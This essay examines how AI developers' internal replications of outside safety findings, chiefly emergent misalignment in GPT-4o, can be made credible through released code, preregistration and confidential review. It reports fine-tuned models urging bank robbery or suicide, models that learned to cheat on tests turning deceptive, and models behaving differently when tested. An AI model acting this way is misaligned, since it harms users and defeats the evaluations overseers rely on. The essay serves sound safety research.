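# Making AI developers' internal replications credible to outsiders

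## What an internal replication is and where outsiders must trust the developer

An internal replication is an experiment first done by outside researchers that an AI developer's own staff repeat on models nobody outside the company can run. The original experiment usually comes from a university or non-profit laboratory, where researchers find something worrying in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and retrain. They then want to know whether the same thing happens in the commercial models that most people use. Many of those are closed models, whose parameters only the developer holds, so the developer repeats the experiment and reports the result. Readers must then decide how far to believe a company about a test of its own product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls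 this companies "checking their own homework" and notes that the practice has a poor record in other industries.

The word "replication" is slightly loose here. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, "replicability" for consistent results when a new study of the same question gathers its own data, and "generalizability" for how far a result applies in other contexts or populations. A developer who repeats an outside experiment on a different model is mostly testing generalizability. A null result (the effect did not appear) therefore doesn't overturn the original finding, and is evidence only about whether the effect extends to the developer's model.

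### Why a finding may not carry over

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned (trained further on a small specialised dataset) to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and found the effect again in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. Only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it in one training run but not in a second that differed only in its random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the run's chance elements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise found that susceptibility varied over almost the full range of its measure across just eight open-weight models. If open models differ this much, nobody can infer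 from them how a closed model will behave.

Comparisons of general safety behaviour are no more decisive. On a benchmark of 72 models controlling a robotic health attendant, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reported a median safety violation rate of 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. *SciHazard* (2026), which scores the harmfulness of answers to dangerous scientific questions, found a similar gap but traced most of it to refusals. Closed models refused 58.2% of requests and open ones 44.0%, but the answers they did give were about equally harmful. It concluded that whether a model is open or closed is a poor predictor of its safety. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) found that a pattern observed in open-weight models also appeared in five closed models at lower levels, so the pattern of a result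 may carry over even when its size does not.

Outsiders cannot establish whether a result holds for a target model just by doing more work on the models they have. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small stand-in models cannot by themselves establish whether their results hold at larger scale or under a different training recipe. Someone has to run the experiment on the target model, and if that model is closed, usually only the developer can. This is why an internal replication is worth having even though outsiders have to trust the developer.

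### Five points of trust

Suppose a university group finds emergent misalignment in an open-weight model, and a developer agrees to repeat the experiment on its closed model. Outsiders then have to trust the developer about five things: the plan, which model was tested, how the experiment was run, the analysis, and the decision to publish.

The developer's team first plans which training data and test questions to use, how many runs to do, and what will count as seeing the effect. If the team makes these choices after looking at results, it can pick whichever ones give the result it wants. Schreiber and Goldstein illustrate how much this can matter with the original emergent misalignment study. Eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour produced misaligned answers 20% of the time, while their 48 preregistered questions did so 6% of the time.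 (Preregistration is a dated, fixed record of hypotheses, methods and analysis that researchers make before they know the results.) A developer hoping to find little misalignment could likewise select questions afterwards that make the effect look smaller.

Next the team loads a model, and a product name is not enough to identify it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, counted three dated versions of GPT-4o available at once. They also cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between versions within three months of 2023. Each version also has several checkpoints behind it, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in its training. Hidden instructions, filters and other software around the model change what users see. Vishwarupe,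 Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, would require authors to state whether they tested a training checkpoint, a launch checkpoint, a version with its refusals relaxed, or the system in production.

Such a statement is not proof, because a provider may, deliberately or by accident, serve a smaller or compressed model under the name of a bigger one, a problem that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalises. Outsiders have devised ways to recognise a model by its answers, but *CertClaim* (2026) finds that many of these methods compare the service with a single reference configuration, so an honest provider who changes a setting can appear to be cheating. All of the methods also require a service that outsiders can query, which a run inside the company does not provide.

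Even a sincere team can make mistakes in executing a replication. Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two consistently susceptible open models, for 40 steps and saved checkpoints. In one run, the model had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 but showed no significant misalignment until later. A developer who stopped at step 8 could truthfully report that the model had learned the task and stayed well behaved. They could not get checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) to 0.03 times the original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

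The length of the training answers can also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. This result depended largely on a difference in response length between the datasets. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A positive control, a run on a model where the answer is already known, would catch some of these failures by showing whether the method can detect the effect.

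The team then has to turn thousands of answers into a number. Schreiber and Goldstein had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, score each answer from 0 to 10, and on a sample of 100 its scores agreed only moderately with those of a second automated judge. They counted as emergent misalignment only the gap between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the same model fine-tuned on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make behaviour slightly worse. A team that used the original model as its baseline would get a different figure. A bad score may also reflect incompetence rather than bad intent. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, two of the eight models lost more than five percentage points of general capability in fine-tuning, which can lower scores without any change of disposition. Reasonable people make these judgement calls differently, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot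 tell how the team made them.

Finally, someone in the company decides whether to release the report and in what form. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Results can go unreported for innocent reasons. The National Academies note that scientists in every field routinely repeat experiments as a step in their next project and never report the repetition. In one documented case, however, AI companies chose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4, under an unstated policy that let a few favoured companies publish the score they preferred and drop the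 rest. (Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.) The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model to see how much scores could differ by luck alone. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap well inside the margin of error, but four models from other companies or laboratories sat between them, so luck alone could change a model's rank relative to those four.

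### What selective reporting does to the evidence

A small calculation shows how much the decision to publish can cost. Say that an outsider starts with a 50% chance that the effect exists in the closed model. The developer's test detects a real effect 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The developer makes one run, finds nothing and says so. A real effect would produce that outcome with probability 0.2, and the absence of an effect would produce it with probability 0.95. Since the starting odds are even, the chance that the effect exists falls to

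0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) = 0.2 / 1.15 ≈ 17%.

Now let the developer make five runs and publish a single reassuring one if it gets any. If the effect is real, all five runs detect it with probability 0.8⁵, about 0.328, so at least one finds nothing with probability 0.672. If there is no effect, a reassuring run is all but certain. The chance falls only to

0.672 / (0.672 + 1) = 0.672 / 1.672 ≈ 40%.

The published report could be identical in the two cases, down to the last comma. And the four unpublished runs may hold far stronger evidence than the one in print:

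| What the developer did | What outsiders see | Chance that the effect exists |
|---|---|---|
| One run | One null result | 17% |
| Five runs, one reassuring run published | One null result | 40% |
| Ten runs, one reassuring run published | One null result | 47% |
| Five runs, all published | Five null results | under 0.1% |
| Five runs, all published | Four detections, one null result | over 99.9% |

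Hiding a result weakens a claim when the result bears on that claim. The 2020 paper *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* gives the everyday example of a woman who takes 100 pregnancy tests, gets one positive, and mentions only that one. Hiding the result of an unrelated drug test would not weaken her claim to be pregnant.

The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that once we know whether the effect exists, the outcome of one run does not change the odds for the next. Real runs share data, questions and code, so they tend to be wrong together. If they always agreed, five runs would provide no more evidence than one, hiding four would gain the developer nothing, and the answer would return to 17%. Leaderboards show the same dependence. In one scenario in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), a first-place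 claim could withstand selection among 11 variants when their scores correlated at 0.42, and among 66 when they correlated at 0.86. Still, repeated runs can disagree without anyone intending it. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models gave a null result on one seed and a significant effect on the other, and a developer with such a model could publish whichever result it preferred.

The reader's biggest problem is not knowing how many runs there were. In the theoretical model of *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender who can run extra experiments in secret loses credibility only if the receiver is unsure how many the sender could have run. If the receiver knows the maximum, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by using every remaining experiment on something uninformative and disclosing all the results. Developers can't easily do this, because a fine-tuning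 run uses little of the computing power they own and no outsider knows the maximum number of runs. As the possible number of hidden runs grows, the 40% rises back towards 50%, at which point the report is worth nothing.

### When silence becomes evidence

A developer's silence is usually weak evidence, because the developer may never have run the experiment. Suppose, with the same test, there is a one-in-five chance that the developer ran it once and would publish only a reassuring result. Silence then raises an outsider's estimate that the effect exists from 50% to about 54%. Silence is much stronger evidence if the developer announces that the run is complete, promises to publish whatever it shows, and then publishes nothing by the promised date. If only an unwelcome result would make the developer break that promise, the probability of silence is 0.8 if the effect is real and 0.05 if it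 isn't, so the estimate rises from 50% to 0.8/0.85, or about 94%.

This is an old argument in the economics of disclosure. If buyers know that a seller has information it could freely reveal, they treat silence as bad news, so the seller does better to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that company managers can avoid this pressure because investors cannot be sure that a silent manager knows anything. A developer that promises to publish a replication can avoid it in the same way unless it also proves that the run took place. If there is an even chance that the work was only delayed, the 94% drops to 63%.

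People may also fail to infer that undisclosed information is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which informed senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the uninformed receivers were not suspicious enough of the missing information unless they got repeated feedback, so someone probably needs to point out a missed deadline.

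### Honest, well done, and applicable

A reader of an internal replication has three questions to ask, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

One question is whether the report is honest, meaning that the developer did what it describes and left out nothing that would change the conclusion. Outsiders can rarely tell from the text, partly because, as the National Academies note, the same act can be an honest mistake or deliberate misconduct. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, based on how much the auditor must take on trust. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

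Outsiders must also trust that the team did the experiment well. The developer who stopped training at step 8 was honest but still produced a misleading null result, and rerunning the same code would repeat the error. König and colleagues split this issue into three questions: whether the estimate is reliable given the sample size, whether the treatment caused the outcome, and whether the experiment measured what the research question was about.

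Outsiders also need to know whether the result applies to the system people use. Even an honest, careful test of a bare checkpoint is weak evidence about a product with filters and hidden instructions around it, and the product may change a week later. Vishwarupe and colleagues, citing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, add a problem specific to AI, which is that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. Full openness about the test does not solve this. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit what developers can claim from evidence that outsiders cannot inspect even in confidence. Such evidence could serve as background but could not support a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release.

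Developers, researchers and regulators have tried or proposed the following protocol elements, none of which covers all five points of trust:

- Released code and prompts let outsiders inspect the method and run it on open-weight models, though not on the closed one.
- A preregistered plan lets readers see whether the hypotheses or the analysis changed after the results came in.
- A promise to publish null results, along with all the others, takes away the developer's choice of which runs the public sees.
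- An outside observer follows the company's staff through the study and reports on how they conducted it.
- In a methodology review, outside experts examine the developer's methods and evidence without repeating the experiment, often from a fuller text than the public gets after redaction, the removal of confidential material before publication.
- An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff.
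- A government institute can test a closed model itself or act as a witness to the developer's own tests.
- A trusted third party can obtain confidential data and code, rerun the study and report whether the same results come out.
- A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or alter, can supply an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware of exactly which code and data it ran.

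## Released code and prompts: OpenAI's repetition of the emergent misalignment finding

The simplest way for a developer to make an internal replication more credible is to publish its code, prompts and training data. OpenAI did this in June 2025, when its researchers repeated the emergent misalignment experiment and extended it to models that nobody outside the company can train. They found the effect again. This result is fairly easy to believe because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product, but outsiders still could not check much of the work.

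### The original experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers were about killing people or taking over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the fine-tuning data. The headline rate of misaligned answers, 20%, came from eight questions they chose afterwards.

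The effect was weaker on open-weight models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen-Coder-32B, the worst affected open-weight model in the original study, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. The same insecure code did not misalign the ordinary chat version of Qwen. Turner and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Trained on these datasets, Qwen-32B gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time and incoherent ones less than 1% of the time. All nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tried showed the effect, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters.

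A reader who commented on Turner and colleagues' post doubted that this is the same effect. The reader noted that the original GPT-4o result on preregistered questions (5.7%) was hardly higher than the 5.2% from a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, one whose refusals had been trained away. The reader thought the new datasets got stronger results because bad medical advice is close to the test questions, which mostly ask for advice or opinions. Turner and colleagues replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending murder is quite a leap, and that the dispute is about what counts as "broad" misalignment. A developer repeating the experiment has to choose between the original and new datasets, and that choice alone could move its result from a few per cent to nearly 40%.

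The original finding was therefore strongest on a closed model, GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues could get it because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune that model. Customers send in data and can query the resulting model, but they can't see its parameters, internal activity or checkpoints. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own benchmark and by 23.1 points on a test of deception.

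### What OpenAI's researchers did

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) kept the original coding requests but had GPT-4o write new secure and insecure answers. They also had it write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset with three random seeds.

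Every dataset of wrong answers produced misalignment, and no dataset of correct answers did. Bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. When the researchers asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

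To measure misalignment, OpenAI's researchers asked each model 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions and had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5 for malice. Answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. This test was stricter than the original, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

OpenAI's researchers then tested models that only the company has. One was a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the experiment it scored 7% for misalignment, and about half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide, with instructions, to a user who had asked how to handle an ordinary problem. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the standard GPT-4o, which suggests that safety training neither causes nor prevents the effect.

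The others were two versions of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the answers a grader rewards more likely. Both versions scored 0% before this training. Rewarding wrong answers made them misaligned in many of the fields tested, and the effect was stronger in the helpful-only version.

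Finally, Wang and colleagues analyzed GPT-4o's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the activity into 2.1 million separate features. They picked the 1,000 features that grew most active after training on wrong answers, and turned each one up to see whether it made the original model misbehave. This left ten features. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made a normal GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made misaligned models behave better. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score on the 44 questions was still 0%.

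### What the release lets outsiders check

Wang and colleagues published their datasets, the code that generated them, the test questions and the graders' instructions, and they list the main training settings in the paper. They do not mention releasing the model parameters, the sparse autoencoder or the full set of answers. They later presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, so it has passed peer review, though peer reviewers do not normally rerun experiments. All this helps more with some of the five points of trust than with others.

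The release does fairly little to show that OpenAI planned its analysis in advance. OpenAI used questions that outsiders had written, which limited its freedom to pick favourable ones. But the researchers mention no preregistration, and they settled at least one rule after looking at results. In early experiments, many answers that the grader had marked as misaligned seemed garbled, off-topic or satirical, so the researchers began discarding such answers, along with refusals, and sampling again. This can raise the measured rate of misalignment. If 10 answers in 100 are malicious and 15 are unusable, the rate is 10% of all answers but 11.8% of the usable ones. For most experiments the researchers also rejected models with more than 15% unusable answers. Because the rule is public, readers can work out that it raised the rates in those experiments by no more than about a fifth.

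Outsiders can partly check which model OpenAI tested. The researchers name the dated release of GPT-4o, the same one that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned from outside the company. The helpful-only models have no public counterpart, however, and a code release could not show which parameters OpenAI loaded. Proving that would require something else, such as secure hardware.

Outsiders can repeat much of the supervised fine-tuning but not the reinforcement learning, for which the researchers used an internal version of OpenAI's training service and an earlier version of the dataset. The researchers also chose how long to train, and for most o3-mini runs they reported the last checkpoint at which the answers were still coherent enough. The same code could have given a null result if training had stopped sooner.

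The published training details are slightly inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that they "re-aligned" a misaligned GPT-4o in 35 steps of four examples each, which makes 140 examples, but they give the total as 120. OpenAI's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives 30 steps and 120 examples. The discrepancy is unimportant, but only a training log could resolve it.

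Released prompts help most with checking the analysis, because anyone can run the grader on answers from an open-weight model and see whether they agree with its verdicts. But outsiders can't regrade OpenAI's own answers. Publishing those answers would take the company little effort and would let outsiders redo the analysis even for the helpful-only models. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of how to prevent emergent misalignment, describes a similar planned release, which includes a dated analysis plan, the seed for every condition and the outputs behind every number in the paper.

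Readers can't tell from released code which runs a company chose not to publish. The paper does include results that a company concerned only with publicity would have left out. Besides the suicide recommendations, the researchers report a failed run on health advice and models trained to cheat on coding tests that scored 0% on the main questions but became more deceptive on others. This is some evidence of candour, but readers still don't know how many experiments OpenAI ran.

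### Checking the explanation on other models

Outsiders have no access to GPT-4o's internal activity, so they can test OpenAI's explanation only on other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, University of Bonn, 2026) tested it on four open-weight models. The researchers also found that fine-tuning strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and jailbreaks. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models raised misalignment rates to as much as 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rates almost back to normal. These results make it more plausible that OpenAI reported a real mechanism, but they cannot confirm any particular number for GPT-4o.

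Other outside evidence is less favourable. *An Emergent Mirage* reports no reproducible shift in the models' internal representations that predicted when misalignment would begin. The representations drifted back and forth during training whether the model was getting better or worse. These experiments tested for a sudden change in the representations as a whole, so they do not directly contradict the persona features finding. But they suggest that finding internal signs of misalignment depends a lot on where researchers look.

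In December 2025, OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same sparse autoencoder to find features that become less active as misalignment appears. Reactivating the strongest of them brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. The post describes the method in detail but mentions no new code or data. Even with those, nobody else could rerun the experiment without the autoencoder and GPT-4o's parameters.

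In 2026 the company took up a different outside finding. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had reported that training a model on texts about misaligned AI can make it misaligned. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines how widely that result holds, the sort of question an internal replication is suited to answer.

In the same year, government researchers tried to repeat a developer's finding. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat during its production training became misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the effect outside that setting in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their code, data and model checkpoints, so others can examine the trained models, which OpenAI's release does not allow. But the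 institute's models are not Anthropic's, so its experiment cannot confirm what happened inside the company.

### Positive controls

OpenAI reproduced the effect, so the main worry is a false positive. The researchers addressed this by also training models on correct answers. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the closed model may be resistant or the developer's method may not work. A positive control helps to distinguish these two explanations.

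Suppose outsiders fine-tune an open-weight model on insecure code and find 100 misaligned answers in 500, a rate of 20%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 500) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points either way. The developer runs its own pipeline on the same open-weight model and gets 19%. It then runs the pipeline on its closed model, gets 4%, and releases the code and prompts.

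If each sample contains 500 answers, the difference between 20% and 19% is well within its margin of error of about 4.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 15-point gap between 19% and 4% has a margin of about 3.8 points, so it can't reasonably be attributed to chance. The control shows that the developer's questions and grader can detect the effect where it exists. Outsiders can also rerun the test that produced the 19% figure, which makes it risky for the developer to make that number up.

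However, outsiders can't rerun the experiment behind the 4% figure. The developer may have tested a different model from the one it names, or reported the lowest of several runs. Even if it did neither, the fine-tuning may have been too weak. A learning rate that suits the open model may barely change the closed one, so readers also need to know whether the closed model learned to write insecure code. If it didn't, the 4% doesn't show whether learning to write insecure code makes that model misaligned. Even if it did, misalignment may have needed more training to appear.

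The 4% also needs a baseline. If the closed model also gives 4% misaligned answers after training on secure code, insecure code has had no measurable effect, and "We did not replicate the finding" would be a fair summary. If it gives 1% after training on secure code, insecure code has raised the rate by about three points. That is a smaller effect than in the open model, but the same summary would be misleading.

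The margin of error is also too small if the 500 answers come from only a few questions, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1 and there are eight questions, the margin on the 20% grows from 3.5 points to about 9.4 when generalising beyond those eight. With 44 questions, it is about 5. This correlation matters less when comparing two models on the same questions.

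A strong positive control also does not show that the method can detect a weak effect. Wang and colleagues' experiments with diluted data suggest a way to test this. When they mixed good and bad answers, mild misalignment required 75% insecure code but only 25% bad health advice. A developer could use such mixtures to make an open-weight model with a misalignment rate of, say, 3% and check whether its pipeline detects the misalignment. The test would be better if outsiders supplied several models without revealing which were misaligned.

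Researchers already use positive controls in this area. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on the bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ran their misalignment tests on them. The scores rose substantially, so a low score on another model was unlikely to mean that the tests could not detect misalignment.

### What a report should contain

Code and prompts are of limited use to readers who don't know how many runs there were or which safeguards were switched on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting such things, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, though they expect it to extend easily to other subjects. Under STREAM a report should give:

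- the threat that the test is relevant to, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with a response
- the number and type of questions, how the testers wrote and checked the scoring criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed (for an automated grader, whether anyone compared it with people or with other automated graders)
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities
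- typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under altered conditions
- human performance on the same test, or another point of comparison and the reason for using it
- the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong and whether the testers preregistered this, predictions about near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements about what they mean

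OpenAI's paper would do well on many of these items, such as the model version, the sample questions and the description of the grader, but its check on the grading covers only one kind of error. For each model they called misaligned, Wang and colleagues read a sample of the worst-scoring answers and confirmed that most were bad. This can reveal answers wrongly graded as bad, but not bad answers that the grader missed. The check was sensible for a positive result, but a developer reporting a null result should read a sample of the answers graded as harmless.

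McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses the reporting of a test, not the test. A developer could answer every item about a badly designed experiment. They also accept that others may be unable to replicate a test of a private model, even from a very detailed report.

### Smaller claims for less access

What should happen when a developer can't or won't release everything? Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the claim should shrink along with the access. Their rules are meant for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Authors would list each safety claim in their paper, the evidence needed to evaluate it, and which of three tiers of disclosure they are asking for:

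| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes, model version, and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky but confidential review is possible | Private access for a review panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary, reasons for redactions and a statement of what reviewers covered | Strong but qualified conclusions |
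| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and of why neither other tier is possible | Background only, and nothing that justifies a release |

The public tier is the default. Reviewers would check that authors had not chosen a more secretive tier than they needed, and the confidential panel could overrule a request for controlled disclosure if the material was not sensitive enough to justify it.

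The proposal covers claims that a model is safe enough or adequately protected, but not purely descriptive numbers, so most of OpenAI's paper would probably fall outside it. In the invented example, "our model gave 4% misaligned answers on this test" is a description, but the developer would have to support the safety claim "our model is not susceptible, so customers can safely fine-tune it" at one of the three tiers.

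The public tier requires that outsiders be able to rerun the experiment behind a claim, so releasing the pipeline would not be enough. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets them do this for GPT-4o's behaviour. If a model has no such service, its developer would need to give reviewers private access before making a strong claim, even if it had published every prompt. This seems right, because outsiders can read the prompts but would otherwise have to trust the developer's account of how the model behaved.

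### The risk of leaks and misuse

Published test material can end up in the training data of later models, because developers collect text from the web in bulk. A model that has already seen the questions may answer them well without behaving any better elsewhere, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training and test data overlapped. The published emergent misalignment datasets are also a hazard, because they consist of thousands of examples of bad behaviour. If Tice and colleagues are right, even texts that discuss misaligned AI can make models worse.

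Encrypting released training data is an easy way to reduce the risk that web crawlers will collect it. Turner and colleagues first put their datasets online as plain text, then compressed them after a reader objected that crawlers would pick them up. Another reader suggested encrypting the files and printing the password beside the download, since crawlers may well open ordinary compressed files. *Correct, Don't Delete* uses training data that its creators release in encrypted form. A script rebuilds each training file and compares it with a recorded hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Outsiders can therefore confirm that they have exactly the same data without anyone posting it unencrypted.

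Encrypting the data with a public password stops crawlers from collecting it, but people can still read it. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could corrupt a model by submitting wrong but innocent-looking data to a developer's fine-tuning service, yet they released their subtly wrong answers, which are data of that kind. The added danger is probably small, because they made the answers just by prompting GPT-4o, and others could do the same.

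That argument would not work for a test containing instructions for making a pathogen. The controlled tier is better there, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend much the same. The developer leaves the dangerous details out of its public report and gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, whose statement appears in the report. Readers have to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, which depend on how confidential review works in practice.

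Controlled disclosure can also help when questions have leaked. A third party could keep a second set of questions private and have the developer run both sets. Suppose the closed model gave 4% misaligned answers on the published questions and 15% on the private ones, while an older open-weight model scored about the same on both. The 4% figure would then probably reflect familiarity with the test.

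## Registered plans and published null results: clinical trials and registered reports

Outsiders can learn from released code how a developer ran a reported experiment, but not whether the developer chose that experiment after seeing the results or how many others the developer left out. Medicine and psychology have had the same problem. Medicine responded with public registries of trials, and some psychology journals began accepting studies before the results existed. Researchers have since measured how well both remedies work.

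### Trial registries

A clinical trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial before they report its results. The largest is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000 after a 1997 law required registration for certain trials. An entry gives the trial's purpose, design, locations and rules on who can take part. It also names the primary outcome, which is the main measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment. If they have registered deaths from heart disease as the primary outcome, they can't easily measure twenty outcomes and then claim that whichever one improved was the primary one. By 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had made registration a condition of publication.

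A registry entry also tells the public that a trial exists, so anyone can notice if its results never appear. For many trials, a 2007 US law requires the sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge) to post results on the registry within a year of the last participant's final measurement for the primary outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit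 on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick an outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that this comparison does not prove that registration caused the fall. In their sample, none of the trials before 2000 were registered and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around then could explain the numbers. They could rule out a shift towards tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones tested the treatment against a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to improve outcomes. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The sample is also small. With two successes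 in 25, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 26%. For comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment.

The trials' dates raise another doubt, because 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. One of them, on oestrogen and narrowing of the arteries, started in 1994 and published its results in 2000, so its researchers could have registered it at most months before publication. Late registration still commits researchers to a primary outcome if nobody has looked at the data yet, but it is weaker evidence than a plan dated before the study began.

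### Registered reports

Registering a study doesn't stop a journal from rejecting it for dull results, but a registered report does, as Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*. The researchers first send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes before the study begins. If the journal approves the plan, it grants "in principle acceptance", which commits it to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. The researchers then usually register the approved plan and run the study. When they return with results, the reviewers check that they kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow, but can no longer object to the approved methods. The journal can still reject the paper if the study fails a quality check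 specified in the plan, such as a positive control.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 52-point gap is large, but researchers were not randomly assigned to one format or the other. Chambers and Tzavella, one of whom edits registered reports at three journals, note that researchers may test riskier ideas when they know a journal will publish the study whatever it finds. The format may also attract people who were already careful about reporting. About half of the hypotheses in published registered reports come from replications, which researchers may be more inclined to attempt when they already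 doubt a finding. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects differences in what people tested. Comparisons of ordinary preregistered studies with unregistered ones have had mixed results on whether preregistration alone lowers the share of positive results, so the journal's advance commitment to publish may account for much of the format's effect.

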